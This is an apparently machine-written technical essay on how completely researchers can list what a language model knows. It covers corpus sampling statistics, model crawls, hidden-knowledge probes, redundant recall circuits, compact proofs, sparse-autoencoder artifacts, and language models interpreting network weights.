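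$$P(\text{known} \mid \text{not listed}) \approx \frac{\pi(1-h)}{\pi(1-h) + (1-\pi)} .$$

If there is a 50% chance that the model knows an item, the item's absence from the list lowers that chance to 1% when the list's recall is 99%, and to 17% when recall is 80%. Feucht and colleagues measured a recall of only 1.6% for their erasure list, so absence from that list barely lowers the chance, which stays above 49%.

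### How much text is enough

A corpus-based method can miss an item simply because the corpus does not contain it. Suppose a phrase begins at a share $p$ of the positions in some kind of text, and a corpus is a random sample of $N$ tokens of that text. The phrase is absent from all $N$ positions with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is close to $e^{-pN}$. Therefore

$$P(\text{at least once}) \approx 1 - e^{-pN}, \qquad P(\text{at least twice}) \approx 1 - (1 + pN)\,e^{-pN} .$$

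The table applies these formulas to a phrase that occurs once per 100 million tokens on average ($p = 10^{-8}$).

| Corpus size in tokens | Expected appearances | At least one | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 300 million | 3 | 95% | 80% |
| 1 billion | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a phrase occurs on average once per 100 million tokens, a model trained on 10 billion tokens of the same kind of text has seen it about 100 times, but a search of 100 million tokens has a 37% chance of missing it. For a phrase with frequency $p$ per token, a 95% chance of including it requires searching about $3/p$ tokens, which for rare phrases is a large part of the training data. For example, a phrase that occurs ten times in the training text has a 94% chance of appearing in a random quarter of that text.

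Requiring a phrase to appear at least twice, as Feucht and colleagues did, removes many accidental fragments but also misses rare phrases when the corpus is small. Their 500 Wikipedia articles contained about 256,000 tokens. A phrase that occurs once per million tokens has only about a 3% chance of appearing at least twice in a sample of that size.

The formulas assume that appearances are independent, but names tend to cluster. If every article that mentions a person uses the name ten times, the expected number of such articles in the 100-million-token corpus is 0.1, and the chance of finding the name falls from 63% to 10%. The two-appearance rule makes no difference here, because one article is enough to satisfy it. The value of $p$ also depends on the kind of text, so reading more of Wikipedia will not help find forum slang.

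Even when a phrase occurs in the corpus, the detector may miss it. If the corpus includes 63% of the known items and the detector finds 80% of those, overall recall is about 50%. Saving the rejected candidates along with the accepted ones makes an item's absence from the results more informative. If " San Antonio" occurred 40 times and the detector never responded, that is evidence about the model or the detector. If it never occurred, the search provides no evidence either way.

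### Whether questioning ends and repeats

A crawl that questions a model ends when the answers contain no new names to ask about. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* tested whether this happens on three narrow subjects, with ten identical runs for each. All 30 runs with GPT-4.1-mini ended. On average, a run found 1,670 names about ancient Babylon, 274 about the German stock index or 163 about a television series. Crawls about Babylon with two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, ended within about an hour.

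The runs that the researchers had to stop after 96 hours were mostly not finding more knowledge. Llama 4 Scout invented database identifiers and strayed to Iraq's central bank, which did not exist until 1947. Teuken, a 7-billion-parameter European model, kept repeating a syllable at the end of a Babylonian king's name, and the program counted each longer version as a new entity. A crawl can therefore continue indefinitely because the model makes things up. It can also end without finding some of what the model knows, if no answer led there.

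Comparing repeated runs shows how much a single crawl misses. The table gives the average agreement between pairs of Babylon runs. "Exact overlap" is the number of names found in both runs divided by the number found in either. "Close matches" is the share of names in one run whose text embedding is nearly the same as that of a name in the other, so different spellings of a name can still match.

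| What differed between runs | Exact overlap | Close matches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 58% |
| The starting subject | 33% | 58% |
| Temperature of 1 instead of 0 | 32% | 57% |
| The model | 27% | 50% |
| The language, after translation into English | 6% | 28% |

Identical runs produced different lists even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most probable token. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of token more random, or changing the starting subject made little further difference. Changing the language had by far the largest effect. Among the completed runs, the number of names ranged from 412 in Turkish to 6,016 in Russian. Some of the low overlap between languages comes from the machine translation, which did not always give a name the same English form. The model comparison includes only the models whose crawls ended.

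Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then checking how many of a second catch are marked. The same calculation gives a rough recall for these crawls. Two runs of 1,670 names with an exact overlap of 33% have about 830 names in common, or half of each run. If both runs drew names at random from the same fixed pool, each would contain about half of the pool's roughly 3,400 names. With close matches instead of exact ones, the estimates are 58% recall and a pool of about 2,900 names.

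These figures are probably too optimistic about obscure names, because some names are less likely than others to appear in a run. The share of close matches was 72% for the quarter of names with the most entries in Wikidata and 49% for names that Wikidata lacks. Only two of the ten runs produced facts about "Celestial Bull". A name with a 20% chance of appearing in each run would be missing from all ten about 11% of the time. However, *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* did not check whether the facts were true, so some of the names that did not repeat may be invented.

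A comparison of two runs showed why names had gone missing. Most often, the second run had never reached the entity that led to the name in the first run, as happened with Tushratta, a king of Mitanni. In other cases, the second run reached that entity, but the model left out the relation leading to the name, or classified the name as an ordinary phrase and did not follow it up. Because a crawl often misses a name for lack of a link to it, asking the model about the name directly might still produce facts.

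To make the output more stable, the researchers kept only the triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. This sensibly removes triples that appear by chance, but it also removes facts that the model rarely states. Keeping the triples from all ten runs would give higher recall but include more errors.

No crawl without a subject limit has ended. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* suggests a rule for judging how complete such a crawl is. Since the Babylon runs ended after about 20 layers of questions, a crawl stopped at layer $n$ should have finished the subjects it reached by layer $n-20$. The first GPTKB stopped after ten layers, so by this rule none of its subjects can be assumed complete.

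### Stored facts that questions do not reach

A model can memorise a text without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* using biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birth city, university and employer. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on the biographies until it could continue them almost perfectly. They then trained it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

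With one biography per person, the model answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always directly followed the name. Using a model more than five times as large and repeating the biographies 1,350 times did not solve the problem. But when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

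To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name. The model had learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, so the person's name alone was not enough to retrieve it. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could read nearly every attribute right after the person's name.

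A crawl of the first model would miss most of these facts, but a search that fed it the start of each biography would find them. The experiment is artificial, since real training data describes well-known people in many ways and often contains questions and answers. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. The problem is therefore most likely to affect facts that appear in a single document or always in the same words.

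Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for a similar gap in three ordinary open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They define knowledge by how well a score $S$ computed from the model separates right answers from wrong ones. For a question with right answers $a$ and plausible wrong answers $\tilde a$, the degree of knowledge is

$$K = \frac{\#\{(a,\tilde a) : S(a) > S(\tilde a)\}}{\#\{(a,\tilde a)\}} .$$

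A $K$ of 1 means every right answer scores above every wrong one. An *external* score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An *internal* score can also use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues say the model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score gives a higher $K$ than every external one.

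They tested about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the reference answer if the model had not produced it, and had another model grade the candidates. The internal score, which came from a linear probe trained on other questions, gave a higher average $K$ than the best external score for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

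On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required every sampled answer to be wrong and the reference answer to have a probability below 1%. A crawl with one prompt per question, or even ten, would almost certainly miss such an answer.

Some of these perfect rankings may be luck, because a question can have few distinct candidates. In the paper's example, about which company makes the Volvo B58 bus, Gemma 2 9B had two right candidates and four wrong ones. A random order would put both right candidates first one time in 15. Luck does not explain the gap in average $K$, which was statistically significant in all 12 comparisons.

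The probe also has limited use for making a list. It can pick out "Volvo Buses" only if someone supplies that answer as a candidate. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose only to 23.7%, from 21.2% for the single answer built from the most probable tokens. Adding the missing reference answers would have raised it to 32.0%. A corpus or a database could supply such missing candidates, which is one reason to combine a probe with text.

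### One layer, two tokens and one neuron

Reading weights avoids the problem of choosing questions, but the GPT-2 filter covers only a small part of the model. It handles only two-token phrases, so the single token " Obama" cannot appear on its list, and longer names can appear only as fragments. It also covers only the first layer, so it misses any phrase GPT-2 first puts together in a later one.

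Within the first layer, the filter follows one attention head and one neuron, although *enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection*, the earlier version of the work, mentions several neurons that respond to known names. The filter cannot find any names that only a different neuron responds to. Neither version measures recall, so it is unknown whether the filter finds most of the pairs that GPT-2 recognises or a small minority.

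Unlike a text search, the filter scores every pair in its range. If " San Antonio" were missing, a researcher could check whether head 7's score was too low or the two tokens contributed too little to the neuron. That would explain why this circuit rejected the pair, but another circuit might still accept it.

Work on factual recall suggests that such alternatives are common. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which layers a model needs to retrieve a fact, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

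They first looked for the earliest layer at which the model had finished processing the name. They copied the internal state at the name from one layer into all later layers and checked whether the answer was still "German". In Llama, this was layer 4.6 on average. Next, they looked for layers that the model could skip. They gave the skipped layers the activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer stayed "German", the model did not need those layers. The remaining layers formed a *path*, which averaged about five layers in Llama.

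Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring the path to end early. They found a second path for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The second paths were longer and ended much deeper, at layer 14 on average in Llama. For about a third of the prompts, the beginning of one path also worked with the end of the other. Their greedy search did not try all combinations of layers, so it may have missed some paths.

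Hochman and colleagues point out that the second paths may be leftovers from training that work only under intervention, so it is unclear whether the models use them in ordinary operation. Redundancy mainly weakens claims that a model lacks a fact, because a researcher who examines one path and finds nothing has not excluded the other. The same may be true of the circuits that recognise names. Redundancy need not make a list shorter, since a method that reads either path could find the fact.

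### Different parameters for different tasks

A model may also recall a fact for one kind of question but not for another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether models store one copy of each fact and use it for every task. The study used 230 facts about capitals, languages, landmarks, companies and musicians, and six tasks, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true.

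In the first experiment, they followed OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training checkpoints, through 105 stages of training. If there were a single copy, a fact that the model could retrieve on one task should also be available on any other task that the model had already learned to do. Let $E(f,t)$ be the first checkpoint at which the model retrieves fact $f$ on task $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ the first at which it retrieves $f$ on any other task, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the first at which it retrieves at least a quarter of the facts on $t$. The prediction is

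$$E(f,t) \le \max\left(E(f,\bar t),\ E(\cdot,t)\right).$$

It failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and task that could test it, and for 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model's failure rate depends on the threshold for counting a fact as retrieved, and fell to 33.5% with the strictest threshold, on a smaller set of combinations.

Facts that first appeared on a choosing or judging task were the least likely to transfer. Excluding transfers to true-or-false judgement, they were available on another task by the expected checkpoint 3–42% of the time, depending on the pair of tasks. The range was 40–90% for facts that first appeared on a task where the model had to produce the answer. A crawl works by having the model produce answers, so it is likely to miss facts that the model can only pick out from a set of options.

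In the second experiment, Elhelo and colleagues looked for the parameters behind each combination by training masks to select a small set of attention heads and neurons whose removal would reduce performance on one fact in one task and nothing else. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected parts reduced performance on the target by 29–89%, depending on the task. Performance on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%.

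This is good evidence that different tasks depend on partly different parameters for the same fact, but weaker evidence that each task has its own copy. The training rewarded masks for damaging only one task, so it favoured parameters specific to that task over those that several tasks share. The selected parameters might also carry a fact from a shared store to one kind of answer. Elhelo and colleagues do not claim to know how many sets of parameters encode each fact, and they tested only facts that the models answered well on every task.

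Letting the model reason before answering made it depend less on any one set of parts. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the parts for a task reduced accuracy on landmarks by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by 12–30% when it reasoned first. Reasoning also made the model more sensitive to removing the parts for other tasks, which suggests that it uses those parts too. A crawl that used several question formats, or let the model reason, might therefore recover facts that a single direct prompt misses.

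### Claims about every possible input

Testing examples cannot establish a claim about all inputs, such as the claim that nothing outside a given list activates a recognition neuron. If a neuron stays inactive on a billion random three-token sequences, its activation rate on such sequences is below about 3 in a billion, at 95% confidence. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 127 trillion three-token sequences, so as many as 380,000 of them could still activate the neuron.

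A researcher can check every two-token input. Running all 2.5 billion pairs through GPT-2's first layer would take about two hours on the graphics card assumed earlier, and would show which pairs activate the neuron when no text precedes them. But the neuron's response also depends on the preceding text, and GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about $10^{4814}$ different inputs. Covering them all requires an argument from the weights that handles many inputs at once.

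The approximate formula for neuron 0.2946 allows a simple argument of this kind. It adds the current token's contribution $s$ to a weighted average of the contributions $c$ that reach the neuron through head 7. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so whatever text comes before token $b$, the neuron's input is at most

$$s(b) + \max_a c(a).$$

If this sum is below the threshold for a given token, no text can make the neuron respond at that token. Computing the sum for each of the 50,257 tokens covers all possible texts.

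This is not a proof, because the formula is inexact. It follows the attention of only one of the layer's twelve heads. A proof would have to add the most that each of the other eleven could raise the neuron's input above the formula's value on any text. If each could add 0.5 (an invented figure), the total of 5.5 would be more than twice the neuron's typical activation on a known pair, and the bound would exclude very few tokens.

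*Positional kernels of attention heads* offers a way to control the other heads on typical text. It treats the tokens as independent random draws and shows that, for heads that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content, the softmax denominator is likely to stay close to its average. Real passages from web text and books mostly fit this. But the result allows exceptions, and a claim about every input has to cover unusual texts too.

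*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) develops a stricter approach and tests it on very small transformers. Each model has one attention head and no MLP, and it reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so researchers can run them all and compare the true accuracy with the accuracy a shorter proof guarantees.

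They first worked out how the models do the task. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the number's size, and the head copies the number it attends to. The proofs use this explanation to reduce the number of cases, and they assume the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out.

The first shortcut also relies on attention being an average. If a model gives the right answer for certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right for sequences that mix them, so the proof only has to check the simpler sequences. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for example that attention hardly depends on the last number. The table gives averages over 151 trained models.

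| Type of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of the head | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter loses 25 more. The difference between the last two rows comes from how the proof adds up worst cases. When two parts of the model depend on the same number, a crude proof takes the worst value of each part separately, even if the two can never occur together. The better version first moves most of the variation into one part, so there is less to double-count.

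This problem grows quickly as a proof combines more parts. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the individual errors were small. But the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate in practice. A proof about all 12 layers of GPT-2 would have to combine far more of these errors.

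Showing that nothing else activates a circuit is also harder than guaranteeing a level of accuracy, because it requires accounting for every input. The second proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy, which leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong. It is actually wrong on about 13,000.

Later work has used the method mainly for other purposes or covered smaller sets of inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a model, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Its experiments use vision models, where a region can consist of slightly altered versions of an image.

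A researcher may be able to prove which tokens can never activate neuron 0.2946 in GPT-2's first layer, whatever comes before them, because the layer's inputs are known exactly and the calculation is short. To conclude that GPT-2 does not recognise a name, the researcher would also have to rule out every other neuron and layer that might respond to it.

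## What a listed item shows about the model

Any item on a list of what a model knows depends on the model, the material searched, and the person or program that interpreted the result. Suppose a researcher runs a language model over Wikipedia and finds a feature that is active on the names of rivers. The model may have learned to represent rivers as a group, but the feature may also exist because Wikipedia mentions so many rivers, or the researcher may have put a simple label on a mixed set of passages.

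An SAE learns from activations, which depend on both the model and the training text. If the text includes many recipes, the SAE can lower its reconstruction error by giving several features to recipes, whether or not the model treats recipes specially. A commenter on the earlier version of the GPT-2 filter wanted to study models without accidentally extracting clusters or statistics of the SAE's training text, and liked the filter because it takes its word pairs from the weights.

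### A neuron whose meaning changed with the corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found an early example of this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets from Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from BERT's last layer and called each number a neuron. They then picked neurons at random and, for each one, read the ten sentences in a collection that had the highest values.

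Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each kind of text. On Quora, its top sentences asked what a song meant. On Wikipedia, they began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who saw only the Quora questions might have concluded that the neuron detects song titles.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and which were random draws. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random draws. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections of sentences. The researchers also took the top sentences along random directions in BERT's activations, and both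 annotators found a pattern in 82% of those sets. A shared pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction for anything.

They attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along any direction tend to share a subject. The four collections occupy different regions, so each has its own furthest sentences. Some patterns did hold in more than one collection. Within a single collection, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's value rose. Only about 6% showed the same trend in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia sets.

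This is more of a problem for labels than for individual items. If a neuron is active on " Hong Kong" in one sentence, no other text can change that. But a different corpus could overturn the conclusion that the neuron detects familiar names, and a list of known names depends on that conclusion. Repeating the search on a second, dissimilar corpus is an easy way to check the label.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting a particular next token may avoid the problem, because their effect is more likely to stay the same across contexts. The paper drew its examples from the Pile, a varied corpus, and each set of examples included text from at least two of the Pile's component collections. It acknowledges that a neuron could still be misleading if its strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

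### SAEs trained on models that learned nothing

Another way to find out how much of an SAE's output comes from the text is to train it on a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but kept the trained embeddings in one version. They also used the models as they were before training. They trained SAEs on each version using 100 million tokens of text.

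In a control, the trained model received a new random vector in place of a token's embedding each time the token appeared. With no consistent input for any word, an SAE should have had little to find.

Llama 3.1 70B was used to score 100 features from each SAE automatically. It read passages that activated a feature and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a set of passages were the ones on which the feature was active. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of these judgments overlapped for trained and random weights, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was larger in the smallest models, where features from random weights scored lower.

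A random network can produce features that are easy to explain because it still responds to each token in a fairly consistent way. If " Kong" always enters as the same vector, random layers will tend to give it a recognisable state, and the SAE can assign that state a feature. Heap and colleagues checked for such features by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_j(t)$ is the share of feature $j$'s total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top passages, the entropy is

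$$H_j = -\sum_t p_j(t)\,\log p_j(t) .$$

The entropy of a feature's activity is zero if the feature is active on only one token, and rises as the activity spreads over more tokens. In trained models, entropy increased with depth, as one would expect if features in later layers stood for more abstract properties. In random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The trained models' features therefore differed from the random models' features, but the usual score did not detect the difference.

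In a list of known phrases, a clear single-word feature is therefore little evidence that the model learned anything. A feature for a phrase is somewhat better evidence, but random attention heads also mix information from nearby tokens, so an SAE might learn a feature for " Hong Kong" on a random network because the pair is common in the SAE's own training text. The features Ferrando and colleagues found have support from outside the SAE, since steering with them changed whether the model refused to answer.

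The GPT-2 filter scores every pair in the vocabulary the same way, whether or not people write it, so with random weights it should list mostly meaningless pairs. The real phrases it lists for GPT-2 must therefore come from information that training put into the weights.

### How features change with the amount of text

The SAE's features can change with its training text even when the model stays the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. It keeps the other training settings fixed and covers four SAE designs on three language models.

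They matched the features of each smaller-data SAE one to one with those of the 500-million version. They did this twice, once by comparing encoder directions $r_j$ and once by comparing decoder directions $d_j$. Feature $j$ has a consistent *counterpart* if both comparisons match it with the same feature $k$. It counts as *shared* if, in addition,

$$\cos(r_j, r'_k) > 0.7 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(d_j, d'_k) > 0.7 ,$$

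where the primes mark directions in the 500-million version. The table gives the results for two designs on Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, while ReLU is the standard design.

| Design and measure | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, consistent counterpart | 76.2% | 83.1% | 85.3% |
| ReLU, shared | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK, consistent counterpart | 66.6% | 80.2% | 83.5% |
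| BatchTopK, shared | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |

SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million activations reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million version, without necessarily finding the same features. In one moderately similar pair of features from ReLU SAEs, the feature from the 5-million version responded to medical words such as "diseases" and "cancer", while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

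The choice of text mattered as well as the amount. Choosing activations that differed from one another as much as possible, rather than choosing them at random, raised automated explanation scores in 79% of matched comparisons but worsened reconstruction. A high explanation score may therefore partly reflect the choice of training data.

Some of the mismatch may come from the random values the SAEs start from, rather than from the data. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier findings that SAEs trained on the same data learn substantially different features when these values differ. Comparing two 500-million versions with different starting values would show how many features are reproducible with the full amount of data.

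These results are a bigger problem for a catalogue of features than for a list of names. When Ghosh and colleagues specified a concept in advance and looked for the single feature that best detected it, accuracy was similar for all amounts of data, so a researcher may be able to find a usable known-entity feature in many different SAEs. But if the list consists of the features themselves, as in "this model has a feature for medical research", an entry may disappear when someone retrains the SAE.

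### Replacing the SAE with a search of its text

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) ask whether trained tools reveal anything that a search of stored activations and text could not. They describe an SAE as a "lossy database" that compresses a large set of activations and their contexts into a fixed set of features. Their alternative, HARP, keeps the activations and contexts and searches them directly.

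They took about 3,900 documents from the Pile, ran a model over them, and stored 26 million activations together with the surrounding text. To interpret a new activation $a$, a language model retrieves the most similar stored activations and reads their contexts. If several are about music, for instance, it averages them to get a music direction $u$ of length 1 and removes that direction:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u .$$

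HARP then searches again with $a'$, so that the next results can reveal a different subject. It requires no training and never gives the language model the text that produced $a$.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on Gemma 2 9B with 200 summaries of US bills and 200 Wikipedia passages. They averaged the activations over each text and asked for the text's five main concepts. HARP's lists covered 1.9 times as much of the texts' content as an SAE's lists and 1.6 times as much as those from an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

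At first, the stored text contained so few legal documents that no stored activation matched the subject of the bills. Adding a small set of other legal documents fixed this, whereas an SAE would need retraining. This supports the idea that a tool can only describe what its text covers. It also makes the comparison on bills less fair, because only HARP received legal text chosen to fill the gap.

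Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that current trained tools do not yet provide significant insights beyond their training data. The concept test only partly supports this, because its questions were about the topic of a passage, which a search for similar text is well suited to find. To show that a tool can provide such insights, a test would need questions about something the model had added, such as whether it recognises a name or which sport it associates with an athlete.

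### Knowledge supplied by the reader

A result obtained without searching a corpus can still depend on outside knowledge, because the person or program reading the model may already know the answer. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in *verbalisers*, language models that describe another model's activations in words. "Privileged" information here means information available only from inside the model being studied.

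In the first test, a verbaliser received activations from text about a subject and was asked for a related fact, such as a country's currency. Across six kinds of fact, a verbaliser trained for this work was right 64% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B and 61% with Ministral 8B. The same language models, given only the original text and the question, scored 64% and 68%. The activations therefore provided no overall advantage on these tasks, and a correct answer was little evidence that the studied model knew the fact.

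Next, they trained models on biographies of people who do not exist. In the first version, traits such as country and favourite food matched the associations of each person's name. The second version shuffled the traits, and the third used invented people and invented traits. The trained verbaliser's accuracy on favourite music fell from 33% in the first version to 6% in the second, and on favourite board games from 42% to 1%. In the third version, its accuracy was zero for every trait.

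The verbaliser did better when Li and colleagues graded its answers about the shuffled model against the original, unshuffled traits. It was often guessing what somebody with that name would like instead of reading what the model had learned. The activations did contain some of the right information. On an enlarged invented set with ten or fewer possible answers per trait, a linear probe averaged 25%, compared with 10% for guessing. The verbaliser still scored zero, even after Li and colleagues also trained it on the invented facts.

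Using a verbaliser to add facts to a list of names would raise the same difficulty. If the verbaliser describes the state at " Tom Brady" as referring to an American football player, that fact may come from its own training. The people Li and colleagues invented are a suitable control, because the verbaliser cannot have learned their traits in training.

### Language models that read weights

The same problem can arise even when the input is only weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, about 125,000 weights per classifier. Claude had no tools and could not run the classifiers, and the prompt did not name their training images.

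Claude correctly identified CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small pictures in ten classes, with 90% confidence. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Ahmed then rearranged one network's outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group of four at its new position but kept using the class names from the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all nine wrong. For example, it took automobile and truck for deer and horse.

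In another test, Ahmed scrambled the values within each group of weights, which destroyed what the network had learned. Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though with only 45% confidence. When given a different network, which classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, Claude described it as a classifier of animal photographs. Claude correctly said that one internal feature responded to green and favoured output 4, but it called that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

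These are mostly single attempts with one model, and reading so many weights without a calculator may be too hard for any model or person. They still show why a correct name is weak evidence when the training data is well known. Claude extracted real structure from the weights, but seems to have taken many of the names from datasets it already knew.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, ran more attempts with the same model and wrote the grading rules in advance. In one experiment, Claude read networks that play Atari games using the console's 128 bytes of memory as input. It named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts and correctly picked out the bytes with the largest weights. But it often identified the game by comparing those bytes with published memory layouts it remembered. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but had no matching layout to recall, and all five answers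 were wrong. Kundu treats finding the bytes as reading the weights and naming them as recall.

A second experiment used small character-level language models trained on Python code, English, or Japanese written in Latin letters. Kundu removed the embedding and unembedding and let Claude analyse the remaining weights with Python, without running the models. Claude identified the training text as English in all 15 attempts, which was correct only for the five on the English model. But all 15 answers correctly included the head that copies repeated text, which Kundu had identified by running the complete models.

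According to Kundu, Takehi and colleagues reported in the original study that GPT-6 Astra identified the training language in all six attempts on similar models. The difference could come from the model reading the weights or the networks being read, so the 15 wrong or lucky answers do not show that the language is unreadable. In Kundu's controls, Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, which suggests that it does not always guess.

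The GPT-2 filter avoids this problem because it calculates with token numbers, which a program converts to words only at the end. Scrambling the words attached to those numbers would not change which pairs of numbers it selects. A person's knowledge matters later, when they decide which pairs are real. Someone who has never heard of " Mountain Caller" might mark it as an error.

### Recovering phrases as a test of the circuit

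In reply to the comment, the GPT-2 filter's author suggested that a list of recovered phrases can validate the explanation of a circuit. The author called this partial "dataset recovery", meaning that the weights reveal some of the phrases from the training data. *Localising recognition* used ten phrases to choose and check neuron 0.2946. A search based on the explanation also returned " Super Bowl" and " Final Fantasy", which were not among the ten. There would be no reason to expect this if the explanation fitted only the original phrases.

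This resembles testing a scientific theory on data that wasn't used to develop it. The circuit could have failed by returning only nonsense. Its success is also unlikely to be due to chance. The filter's list contains dozens of real names and phrases. If GPT-2 knew 100,000 pairs, as in the earlier invented example, a random list of 192 pairs from its vocabulary would have less than a 1% chance of containing even one of them.

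The result is strong evidence that the weights used by the filter contain information about which words go together. It is weaker evidence for the complete account of how head 7 and neuron 0.2946 recognise a pair, because other calculations from GPT-2's weights, including head 7's affinity scores alone, also recover real pairs. Supporting the account in detail would require showing that the full filter produces a cleaner list than simpler versions do when the lists are the same length. The author reports that adding the neuron's score greatly reduced the nonsense, but did not publish graded lists for comparison.

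The author chose the neuron and thresholds informally. A stricter test would fix the neuron, thresholds and grading rules before producing the list, and leave out any phrases used to choose them. It would include a matched null so that the graders could not mistake ordinary pairs of name-like words for a success.

Even then, researchers would have to run a forward pass to confirm that the neuron responds to each pair, and another experiment to test whether the response affects GPT-2's output.

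A recovered phrase also does not identify the document it came from. " Hong Kong" occurs in almost any large collection of English text, so finding it in the weights does little to distinguish GPT-2's training data from other collections. A better test would use a model whose training text is public. Researchers could produce the list first, then count how often each pair occurs in that text and compare the counts with those for other pairs of equally common tokens.

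### Combining methods and matching claims to evidence

The methods depend on different things, so one can often check another. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares descriptions based on the text that activates a feature with descriptions based on the feature's effect on the model's output. It tests whether each description fits the feature's inputs and whether it fits the feature's effects. Combinations of three methods consistently did best on both tests. For a recognition feature, an input description can show when the feature is active, while an output description can show whether it makes an answer or a refusal more likely.

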